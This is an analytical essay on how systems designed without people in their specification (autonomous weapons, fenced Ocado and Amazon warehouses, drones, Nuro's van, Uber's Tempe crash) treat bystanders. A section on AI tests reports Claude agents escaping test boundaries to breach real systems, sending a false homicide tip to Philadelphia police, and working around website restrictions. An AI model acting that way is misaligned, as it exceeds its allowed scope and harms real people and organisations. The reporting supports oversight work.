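Ukraine also rewards its units for taking prisoners. Under a government scheme, drone units earn points for hits they can prove with video, and exchange the points for equipment. According to figures made public in late 2025, units earned 12 points for killing a soldier and 120 for capturing one with a drone's help. Officials have changed the values several times, so these may no longer apply.

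The scheme is close to an objective function for people. If a unit cares only about points, and a failed capture earns nothing because the soldier escapes, trying to capture him is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a prisoner earned the same 12 points as a kill, the unit would never gain by attempting a capture.

Ukrainian officials have explained the premium by saying that Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. The objective therefore includes people on Ukraine's side again, even though none of them is on the battlefield. This looks like a version of incidental protection in which enemy soldiers benefit from Ukraine's wish to bring its own soldiers home.

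A unit that cares about the enemy would behave differently from one that cares only about points in at least one situation. Suppose a badly wounded Russian soldier is lying in a field where nobody can reach him. The law forbids killing him because he can no longer fight, so a unit that cares about him, or about the law, will leave him alone. A unit that cares only about points gains nothing by sparing him, and might earn 12 by killing him if the video's reviewer accepts the claim. How reviewers treat such videos would therefore be better evidence of motive than the premium for captives.

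Both motives may be present, and the 120 points for capturing a soldier can save his life whatever the motive. But protection based on exchange value could weaken if the two countries stopped exchanging prisoners, and it doesn't extend to villagers, who have no exchange value. The video requirement may help villagers more. An American unit in Vietnam could report a dead farmer as an enemy with little fear of contradiction. When a unit has to submit video, reviewers have a chance to spot the mistake if they are looking for dead civilians as well as exaggerated claims.

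### The Red Cross position

An autonomous weapon has no operator watching for a cardboard sign offering surrender. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. In sensor readings, the two movements could look alike. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

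The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. It would also ban any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The remaining autonomous weapons would face several limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A truck that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones.
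- Users would have to limit how long the weapon operates, over how large an area, and how many strikes it makes.
- Users could activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off in time. Where necessary, it would have to destroy or disable itself.

In effect, the ICRC accepts a fairly crude objective if the constraints are strict. A weapon that attacks anything with the signature of a certain tank distinguishes only between that tank and everything else, so its users have to protect everybody it cannot recognise by choosing where and when it operates. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. They aim the weapons at missiles, radars or ships, generally where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The ICRC worries that newer weapons, such as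 swarms and munitions that circle in search of a target, are weakening this practice.

None of the limits depends on where friendly troops are, so an army could not relax them by replacing infantry with robots. The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from taking feasible precautions. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and the army could have used a slower one that left time to do so, the law may require the slower one.

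### Can anyone know that an area is empty?

Armies track their own units, but most civilians do not report their positions to the military. Planners therefore have to infer that an area has no civilians, often from not seeing any.

Not seeing anyone is weak evidence that a place is empty when people are hiding. Suppose planners think there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody is living in a ruined farm, and that a day of drone video would reveal an occupant half the time. If the video shows nobody, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. A second, equally informative day would bring it down to about 10 per cent. But if the occupants never go out in daylight, another day of watching adds nothing.

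An area that is empty when a commander activates the weapon may not stay empty, either. The ICRC says that commanders must make sure every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Suppose civilians wander into each square kilometre at random, on average once every 100 hours. The chance that at least one arrives is

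1 − exp(−A × T/100)

where A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours. For one square kilometre and one hour, it is 1 per cent. For 10 square kilometres and a full day, it is 91 per cent. The rate is invented, but the formula shows why the ICRC wants to limit both area and duration. Halving both cuts the expected number of arrivals by three-quarters.

The assumption that an area is empty is most plausible in open sea far from shipping lanes or inside a guarded fence, and least plausible in a town or half-abandoned village. A strict reading of the ICRC's limit would therefore rule out autonomous weapons in and around the settlements where much of the fighting in Ukraine takes place.

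A defender of autonomous weapons could object that this limit might lead to more civilian deaths. An army that is barred from using a weapon that reliably recognises tanks might shell the village instead, and the proposed treaty would not stop it. The ICRC argues that commanders cannot judge whether an attack is lawful if they do not know what their weapon will strike, or when and where. That argument does not depend on which weapon kills fewer civilians. Someone who thinks a person must be able to judge each attack can therefore accept the limit without a comparison with artillery, though someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will want that comparison first.

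### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin drawing up rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They gave themselves two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report from the talks in Geneva. Most governments favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

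The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some of them objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused the word and that the instrument's legal status is unsettled. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can block the result. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

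Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but can regulate. The decision does not commit governments to the ICRC's condition that civilians be absent. If they define autonomy as the ICRC does, the new rules will also leave out remotely controlled robots like those at Lyman.

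## Warehouses and AI tests built on keeping people out

A warehouse company can keep people out of an area with a fence, whereas a commander near a half-abandoned village can rarely be sure that no civilians are present. Inside the fence, robots can carry shelves at full speed without software for recognising people.

Suppose the parcel company opens a sorting depot. It could account for people in the robots' specification by requiring sensors to detect them, speed limits near them and tests with dummies. Or it could lock the doors and tell the robots to maximise parcels per hour, relying on the boundary rather than the specification to protect people. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an optimiser drives whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level. This is safe here as long as faster sorting inside the depot doesn't harm people, so the boundary has to contain the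 robots' effects as well as keep people out.

### Fenced floors and shared floors

Fortune (2019) describes an Amazon warehouse where robots moved six-foot shelves behind a chain-link fence. When a toy fell on the floor or the robots got into a traffic jam, a worker named Taillon went in to fix the problem. She wore a light-up belt, part of a device Amazon calls a vest, which made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change route. Amazon had more than 200,000 such robots by then, twice as many as a year earlier.

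The belt works much like a friendly aircraft's transponder. The robots respond to its signal rather than to the person, so it does not protect anyone who enters without a belt.

Amazon's Proteus, a wheeled robot introduced in 2022, moves carts among employees with no fence, so its designers had to include people in the specification. The robot projects a green beam onto the floor ahead, stops when somebody steps into its path and continues when they leave.

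Two international standards describe what such a specification needs. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including wheeled warehouse robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mainly arms bolted to the floor. Its 2025 revision absorbed earlier guidance on people working beside robots, and refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because whether an arm is safe to stand beside depends partly on what it holds, such as a sponge or a knife.

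ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks to detect people in their path. The tests use a cylinder 20 centimetres thick and 60 centimetres long, lying across the route, and a thinner upright one about the size of a shin. The parcel company could therefore not sell its pavement robot as a warehouse truck unless the robot could detect somebody lying down. In effect, though, designers can keep people out instead of detecting them, because the standard relaxes the requirement in areas closed off by barriers, provided that opening a gate stops the trucks.

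Some robots are allowed to touch people if they do so gently. Guidance incorporated into ISO 10218 suggests force limits for each part of the body. A robot may press on the chest with about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65 newtons.

Other robots must stop before they touch anyone. A simplified version of the formula for the distance they must keep is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

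Here v_h is the speed at which a person might walk towards the robot, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the sensors and controls take to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the braking distance, and C is an allowance for outstretched arms and measurement errors. The formula was written for robot arms, but the arithmetic is the same for a robot on wheels.

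Suppose a robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and needs an allowance of 20 centimetres.

| | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.12 m | 2.45 m |
| Robot travels before it brakes | 0.30 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.38 m | 2.67 m |
| Allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Distance to keep | 2.0 m | 6.1 m |

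IFSEC Global gives a top speed of four metres a second for the robots in a warehouse that the online grocer Ocado ran at Andover, in southern England. If people worked among robots moving that fast, each person would need a clear circle more than 12 metres across. With nobody on the floor, that space isn't needed, and the robots can pass close to each other at full speed.

The specification for machines on a fenced warehouse floor has no category for people, which makes it the crudest possible by the standards used for weapons. This is not a problem as long as the fence keeps people out.

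### The fires at Andover and Erith

At 1.41 am on 5 February 2019, a robot at Ocado's Andover warehouse caught fire while charging. An electrical fault in a charging unit had set the robot's plastic lid alight, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs what happened next, partly from Ocado's camera footage.

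An air-sampling system failed to detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 2.15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2.26, but at some point staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started. It burned for four days and destroyed the building.

The robots had worked on top of two storage grids that were "not designed for human access". Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. The fire authority contrasts them with traditional warehouses, where aisles for forklift trucks separate the racks. Companies build those aisles so that drivers can reach the goods, but an aisle can also slow a fire and give firefighters a way in, which looks like incidental protection. Ocado had no drivers on the grids and so needed no aisles, which left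 firefighters and neighbours without whatever safety the aisles would have given them.

According to Coresight Research (2019), firefighters and their union told The Times that crews could not see through the smoke and risked falling into deep voids in the grid, so they had to fight the fire defensively. One firefighter said they also had to dodge moving robots. Ocado replied that its system would have cut power to the robots once the fire alarm went off. If both accounts are accurate, something went wrong with the alarm or the shutdown. Either way, firefighters are among the people who may enter a fenced area without a belt.

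More than 300 firefighters attended at the peak, according to FIRE Magazine's *Robot wars*, and four went to hospital after inhaling smoke but were soon released. About 100 residents had to leave their homes, and the emergency services set up a 500-metre exclusion zone because of ammonia on the site.

The public paid for part of this. The fire service had no power to recover its costs from Ocado or its insurers, Logistics Manager reports, and a review of the fire cost another £164,000. But losing an entire warehouse gave Ocado a strong reason to take fire seriously, even without a bill from the fire service. A company with no people on its grid still has goods and robots there, and protecting them from fire also protects the neighbours.

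Only some of this can be blamed on the absence of people. The review named Ocado's delay in calling for help and the sprinkler shutdown as contributory factors, and staff could have made both mistakes in an ordinary warehouse. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) adds that, given those factors, nothing firefighters did could have saved the building. The layout probably made the fire harder to reach once it had spread. An engineer found the fire when the automatic detectors did not, which shows one use of having people present.

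In July 2021 three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, on the edge of London, and started another fire. It damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, according to London South East, and press reports mentioned no injuries. The collision created a fire risk while people were elsewhere in the building, although designers might reasonably consider only repair bills when robots collide with nobody nearby. Two fires are too few to show whether the smaller loss at Erith came from improvements after Andover or from luck.

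### Injuries among the people beside the robots

Most people in a robotic warehouse never go behind the fence around the robots. They stand at its edge, where robots bring them shelves, and pick out the goods customers have ordered. The robots cannot run them over, but can still affect how fast they have to work.

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) examined this in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, using yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker had to miss days of work. Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but 77 per cent more injuries without missed days, such as sprains and strains.

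George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked with robots said the job was less exhausting, and some preferred it to a traditional warehouse, but they also reported picking targets that were in some cases two to three times as high. An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), found a larger gap, with about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones.

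Whether workers are better off depends on how common each kind of injury was to begin with and how bad each kind is. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 4 severe and 4 minor injuries a year for every 100 workers. By the study's percentages, a robotic one would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 minor injuries. The total rises from 8 to 9.5, with 1.6 fewer severe injuries and 3.1 more minor ones, so the robots have reduced overall harm if a severe injury is more than about twice as bad as a minor one. That seems true of a broken bone compared with a sprained wrist, but it is less clear when the minor injury is a strain that causes permanent pain without keeping the worker at home.

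Other investigators report that robots made serious injuries more common. According to Engadget, Reveal found that between 2016 and 2019 the serious injury rate was 50 per cent higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. OnLabor cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, which put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54 per cent higher than at other sites.

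Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal and the unions count an injury as serious if the worker has to move to lighter duties, even without missing a day. Ravindran and colleagues classify the same injury as non-severe. This difference can explain why the totals rise, but probably not why they rise so much. Applying both of the study's percentages to the unions' broader category gives a 54 per cent rise only if non-severe injuries were initially about four times as common as severe ones. Robotic warehouses may also have been newer or busier than the rest, and a simple comparison of rates doesn't correct for that.

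Some of the evidence is consistent with harm having moved from behind the fence to its edge. The rise in minor injuries was especially sharp around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when orders peak and everybody has to work faster. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the US workplace safety agency, told Reveal that injuries will increase if robots move products faster and workers have to keep up. On this account, the objective of maximising throughput applied to the pickers as well as the robots. They form one production line, so speeding up the robots puts more strain on the pickers' wrists.

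Leif Jentoft, a founder of a company that makes robotic picking arms, gives a different explanation. He told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from customers who want fast delivery, and that robots can meet that demand without putting pressure on workers. He has a commercial interest in robots, but he is right that a manager chooses the target. A company could let robots do the walking and lifting and still ask for only 150 items an hour.

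The fence may matter less than what the robots do. Robots like Proteus, which share the floor with people, could raise the pace of work just as much if they brought goods to people faster. Comparing fenced and shared floors with the same picking targets would help separate the effect of the fence from the effect of the robots' work. Comparing fenced floors with different targets would show how much of the harm a manager could avoid without changing the robots.

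The pickers are also the company's own staff, so under Shavell's theory it should protect them without much outside pressure. That protection seems to have worked better for the injuries that the company notices most. Greenwood points out that traditional safety measures concentrate on lost workdays and may miss repetitive strain. Severe injuries, which take workers off the line, fell. Robots would have reduced them anyway by taking over heavy lifting, so the pattern doesn't prove that the company responded only to what it measured. But a designer who used lost workdays to measure workers' safety would see only the improvement.

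### AI tests that reached real people

AI developers also keep people out when they test agents, which are models that act through software instead of only answering questions. Before releasing an agent, they test it where they expect its mistakes to hurt nobody. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the agent might try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Everyone on the network is fictional, so the agent is allowed to attack anything it finds there.

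In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, about one in 47,000 runs, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review missed this incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. To learn where else its boundary had been open, Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan marked 9.2 million of them for closer reading, and the search found no other incidents as bad.

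In all four incidents, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. As is standard for this kind of test, the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models to prevent cyberattacks. The testers had removed a protection because they thought no bystanders were present, much as the planners of free-fire zones did in Vietnam.

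Claude also repeated the mistake that soldiers made in those zones. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

An agent in this position can use probability to decide how far to trust what the testers told it. If it starts with a 1 per cent chance that the network is real, then sees something 20 times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one, such as a company website full of current news, Bayes' rule raises the chance to about 17 per cent. If attacking a real company is ten times as bad as abandoning a simulated test for no reason, the agent should stop whenever that chance is above 9 per cent. An agent that dismisses the evidence keeps its estimate at 1 per cent and continues.

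In one test, the British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, so the only boundary between Claude and everyone else online was the intended scope of the task. In nine of 43 runs Claude went beyond that scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

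Nine in 43 is a much higher rate than one in 47,000, but the two rates come from different models and tasks, and the institute may have counted milder actions. The difference is still what we would expect if a technical barrier, even one with occasional gaps, works better than an instruction to stay within scope.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for sending in tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

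Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) discloses the false homicide tip along with several other cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions Claude had been given. They barred it from logging in or opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

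The gap in this specification is fairly easy to understand, because the list covers the ways a web agent usually causes trouble. A made-up tip breaks nothing and costs nothing to send, so it does not look destructive until one thinks of the detective who might read it, or the victim's family. Nobody had closed the test off from these people. A fixed list of forbidden actions protects only the people its writer thought of, and the testers used the pages as practice material even though they knew the pages were real.

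The tip did little harm because it went to spam and no investigator received it, as the police confirmed in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A test on a thousand pages produces a thousand small results that nobody is waiting for, so a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks.

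In other cases Claude worked around restrictions on websites. It ran commands on a university's server when it could not reach a tool it needed, and it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

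No Anthropic employee was in danger during any of these tests, and if an agent had stopped to ask, the company would usually have lost some time and received an incomplete result. Under the competitor hypothesis, designers in this position can choose a more cautious default. That was possible here, but the agents did not reliably have such a default.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing Claude's training to make the behaviour less likely. The company is therefore changing both what its agents can access and the specification of what Claude should do, but it restricted access first.

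Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said it was encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the cases voluntarily and that they showed the need for independent verification. The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four cybersecurity incidents with access to records and employees.

### When keeping people out is the safest design

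Safety engineers would object that keeping people out is often the best protection available, not a shortcut. They usually prefer to remove a hazard, then to put a guard around it, and only then to rely on warnings and training. A fence works without having to tell a person from a heap of clothes. The 40 per cent fall in severe injuries is consistent with this view, though it probably resulted more from robots doing the lifting than from the fence.

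The objection is strongest where recognition is unreliable. If people cross the paths of robots on a shared floor 50,000 times a year, and the robots fail to stop once in 100,000 times, there will be one collision every two years on average. Fencing off the same robots and removing their ability to detect people is safer only if somebody gets in front of a moving robot less than once every two years. A well-guarded floor with gates that stop the robots can probably keep entries that rare, but an open doorway with a warning sign cannot.

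Designers can also keep a cheap detector inside the fence. If it stops the robots nine times out of ten when someone enters, up to five people a year can get past the fence and the warehouse will still be as safe as the shared floor. The detector is easy to cut from the budget because it does nothing in a normal year.

The case for keeping people out is even stronger in tests of AI agents. Anthropic has acknowledged that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well by itself, is not enough, at least in the short term. A developer that cannot yet specify good behaviour on real websites has strong reason to test its agents elsewhere.

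Keeping people out protects them only from hazards the boundary can contain. A chain-link fence stops a robot but not smoke, and a simulated network offers no protection if a cable connects it to the real one. Designers also have to allow for people who will cross the boundary in an emergency, when they may not be wearing the belts and the person who knows how to shut everything down may have gone home.

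A warehouse robot can stay behind a fence for as long as it is in use, but developers test an AI agent because they intend to release it, and it will then encounter the people whom the tests kept out. Tests that use only fictional networks give little evidence of how a model will act when real people are involved. Taking the tests offline protects the Philadelphia police until the agent is released, but someone still has to write the instruction about tip forms.

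## Road vehicles and aircraft with nobody aboard

Designers of driverless cars and drones have to account for bystanders in the specification, because nobody can fence off a city's streets or the ground beneath a flight path. The effect of removing the people aboard on the design objectives depends partly on whether the same accidents hurt both them and bystanders.

An Air India jet crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 241 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Anything that had kept it flying would have saved both groups. Shared fate means that the same event endangers people aboard and people outside, so preventing it for the sake of one group also protects the other.

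A car can kill a pedestrian without injuring its driver, and some features that protect the driver endanger people outside. Thick roof pillars keep the roof from crushing the occupants when a car rolls over, but they also hide people crossing the road from the driver. The economist Michelle White estimated in 2004 that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people.

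The shield hypothesis should therefore do best in the air, and the competitor hypothesis on the road.

### Staying up for the passengers' sake

Airliner rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers meet this standard with spare engines, hydraulics and computers. These also protect people living under the flight path, though the engineers who chose them were mostly thinking of the passengers.

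This protection was always partly deliberate. American pilots must normally stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle when they cross a town, and high enough that, if an engine fails, they can make an emergency landing without undue hazard to people below.

An ejection seat can let a pilot survive a crash that kills people on the ground. In December 2008, a Marine Corps F/A-18 lost both engines on its way to an airfield in San Diego. The pilot ejected and survived, but the jet hit a house and killed four members of one family. Fighters are therefore an imperfect comparison for drones, because their pilots can escape without preventing the crash.

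Even so, the American military used them for comparison. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study counted accidents that destroyed an aircraft, killed somebody or did at least $1 million of damage.

| Aircraft | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Pioneer drone | 334 |
| Hunter drone | 55 |
| Predator drone | 32 |
| F-16 fighter, with a pilot | about 3 |

Early drones lacked many of the backup systems standard in crewed aircraft. The shield hypothesis predicts this, but the missing backups were not the only reason the drones crashed. The Predator began as a cheap demonstration project and went to war before engineers had finished developing it. Its pilots could not feel the aircraft shake or hear the engine falter, and the radio link sometimes failed. Commanders could also send it into weather or danger that they would have kept a crewed aircraft out of.

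Leaving out a backup system could look sensible when nobody is aboard. Suppose a backup costs $600,000 and cuts the chance of losing the aircraft over its lifetime from 30 to 20 per cent. On a $4 million drone, it saves $400,000 on average, so the buyer leaves it out. If the aircraft carried a pilot who would die in the crash, and whose life the buyer values at $10 million, the backup would save $1.4 million on average and the buyer would include it. If one crash in a hundred kills someone on the ground, valuing that person's life at $10 million too adds only $10,000 to the average saving.

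On a $30 million drone, the same backup saves $3 million and is worth buying even with nobody aboard. The history roughly fits this pattern. The Reaper, a larger and much more expensive successor to the Predator, has triplicated flight controls. From 2009 to 2013 its serious-accident rate was about 3 per 100,000 flight hours, against about 5 for the Predator and 2 for the F-16. Experience must have helped too, since the Predator's rate had fallen a long way with no pilot to protect. Protecting an expensive machine also made people on the ground safer, much as Ocado's neighbours benefited from the company's wish not to lose another warehouse.

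More than 400 large American military drones crashed between 2001 and 2014, and The Washington Post found no deaths in the records it reviewed. Most of those drones flew over thinly populated country or near bases. This kept the high accident rate from endangering many people, but companies that want to fly over suburbs won't have that protection.

In December 2024 two Amazon delivery drones fell at a test site in Oregon. Their sensors misread the distance to the ground in the rain, so the software registered a landing and cut the motors in mid-air. An earlier model had switches that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had left them off the new one. The company disputes that the missing switches caused the crashes. Carrying passengers doesn't guarantee that an aircraft will have a backup either. Boeing let a single sensor trigger an automatic system on the 737 MAX that pushed the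 nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### Rules that count the people below

Once no crew needed the aircraft to stay up, regulators had to write down what they wanted for everyone underneath. A simple version of the sum is

expected deaths per flight hour = λ × A × D

where λ is the number of uncontrolled crashes per flight hour, A is the area a crash would hit, and D is the number of people per square metre. It assumes that everyone in the area is outdoors and dies.

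A drone that hits 10 square metres when it crashes would kill an average of 0.05 people per crash over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. To keep deaths to one in a million flight hours, roughly the target in the risk assessment that European regulators use for drones, it could crash no more than once in 50,000 hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it could crash once in 100 hours. The Predator of 2003 had a serious accident about every 3,000 hours. A drone that unreliable would easily meet the target over farmland but crash about 16 times too often over the city. An actual Predator would miss the city target by more, because it is much bigger than the drone in this example.

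From 2016, American rules for small drones generally banned flights over people who were not involved in the operation, unless those people were under a roof or inside a stationary vehicle. Since 2021 the rules have allowed some such flights, depending on how badly the drone could injure someone it hit. The force limits for robots that touch warehouse workers are similarly based on injury. Drones in the lightest class may weigh up to 0.55 pounds and must have no exposed blades that could cut skin. A drone in the next class must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. A rigid one-kilogram drone that falls ten metres hits with almost 100 joules.

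Removing the crew also lets designers sacrifice the aircraft to protect people on the ground. If a drone's engine fails over a town, its software can open a parachute or steer the drone into a pond, destroying it. A pilot on board would need great courage to choose the pond. Aircraft therefore give some support to both hypotheses. Designers dropped backup parts when they removed the crew, as the shield hypothesis predicts, but they also became free to sacrifice the aircraft, and a rule that counts people on the ground gives them a reason to do so.

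### Nuro's van without a windscreen

Nuro, a Californian company, promoted its small electric delivery van by arguing that because the van carried only groceries, its designers could put the safety of people outside it first. They could make the front soft, keep the body narrow, and have the van swerve into a parked truck to avoid a child. A manufacturer cannot promise that swerve in a car full of passengers, and surveys suggest few people would buy a car designed to do it.

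American vehicle standards were written for vehicles with drivers, so Nuro asked to be exempted from the requirements for mirrors and a windscreen of approved glass, and from part of the rule on rear visibility. It said it would replace the windscreen with a panel that absorbs energy if the vehicle hits a pedestrian, and that a body without mirrors could have rounder edges and take up less of the road.

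The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, granted Nuro a temporary exemption in February 2020. The transport secretary, Elaine Chao, said that mirrors and windscreens "no longer make sense" on a vehicle with nobody aboard. Only the windscreen exemption waives occupant protection, though the whole decision is sometimes described that way. Approved glass is meant partly to avoid cutting people and to keep them inside the car, whereas mirrors are for seeing other road users. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* leaves most of the rear-visibility rule in force and waives only the limit on how long the camera's picture may stay on after the vehicle stops reversing.

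According to the US Department of Transportation, one legal ground for Nuro's exemption was that it would make a low-emission vehicle easier to develop or test without unreasonably lowering the vehicle's safety. The legal grounds did not depend on a finding that pedestrians would be safer. Safe Car News reports that Nuro could build up to 5,000 vans over two years while the regulator monitored them.

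NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) rewrote crash-protection standards that had assumed a steering wheel and a driver's seat. The agency presented the rule as maintaining the same level of protection for passengers in driverless cars. It also stopped applying several crash standards to vehicles that cannot carry people, which is reasonable because they have no occupants to protect.

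Neither decision required manufacturers to spend the savings on protecting people outside the vehicle. The United States had no standard for protecting pedestrians hit by the front of a car, so a rival could have removed the seats and airbags, left the front hard steel and kept the money. Nuro instead unveiled a van in 2022 with an external airbag for pedestrians.

The design of Nuro's van is good evidence of what designers can choose to do when nobody is aboard, but it doesn't show whether those choices reduce injuries to pedestrians. Nuro has advertised more than a million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, but many of those miles were driven in ordinary cars with a safety driver. Human drivers injure a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million miles, according to the benchmark that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses for the streets where it operates. A fleet only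 as safe as human drivers would therefore have a 71 per cent chance of driving a million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Nuro has since turned to supplying its software for other companies' cars, including robotaxis with passengers, so the van may never drive far enough to show whether it injures fewer pedestrians.

The van's speed limit may have protected pedestrians more than its soft nose did. The van belonged to a legal class of vehicles that go no faster than 25 miles an hour. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has estimated that a pedestrian hit at 23 miles an hour has a 10 per cent risk of dying, and one hit at 42 has a 50 per cent risk. Driving slowly would also make a car with passengers less dangerous to pedestrians, but the passengers might not accept the low speed.

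### The pedestrian Uber's software could not place

Cars with people inside show whether having an occupant to protect leads designers to consider people outside the car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

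The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
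| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software used labels in a way that caused trouble. It predicted an object's movement from the object's past positions and from a typical goal for its category, such as continuing along a lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her past positions, so it treated an object moving steadily across the road as stationary. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other".

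The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still have used a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The shortcut is understandable, because a crosswalk is a strong clue to where a person is going, but the designers had in effect specified where pedestrians ought to walk rather than where they do.

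Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. The central strip had a brick pattern that looked like a path, alongside signs telling people not to cross. In June, on a day with a concert nearby, the city counted 66 pedestrians using that stretch of road in 24 hours. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, PBL argues that any process for identifying hazards should have caught such an inadequate set of categories.

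### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking. During that second, the software was to check the hazard and look for another path, or the employee was to take over. The software did not warn her when the second began. She had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

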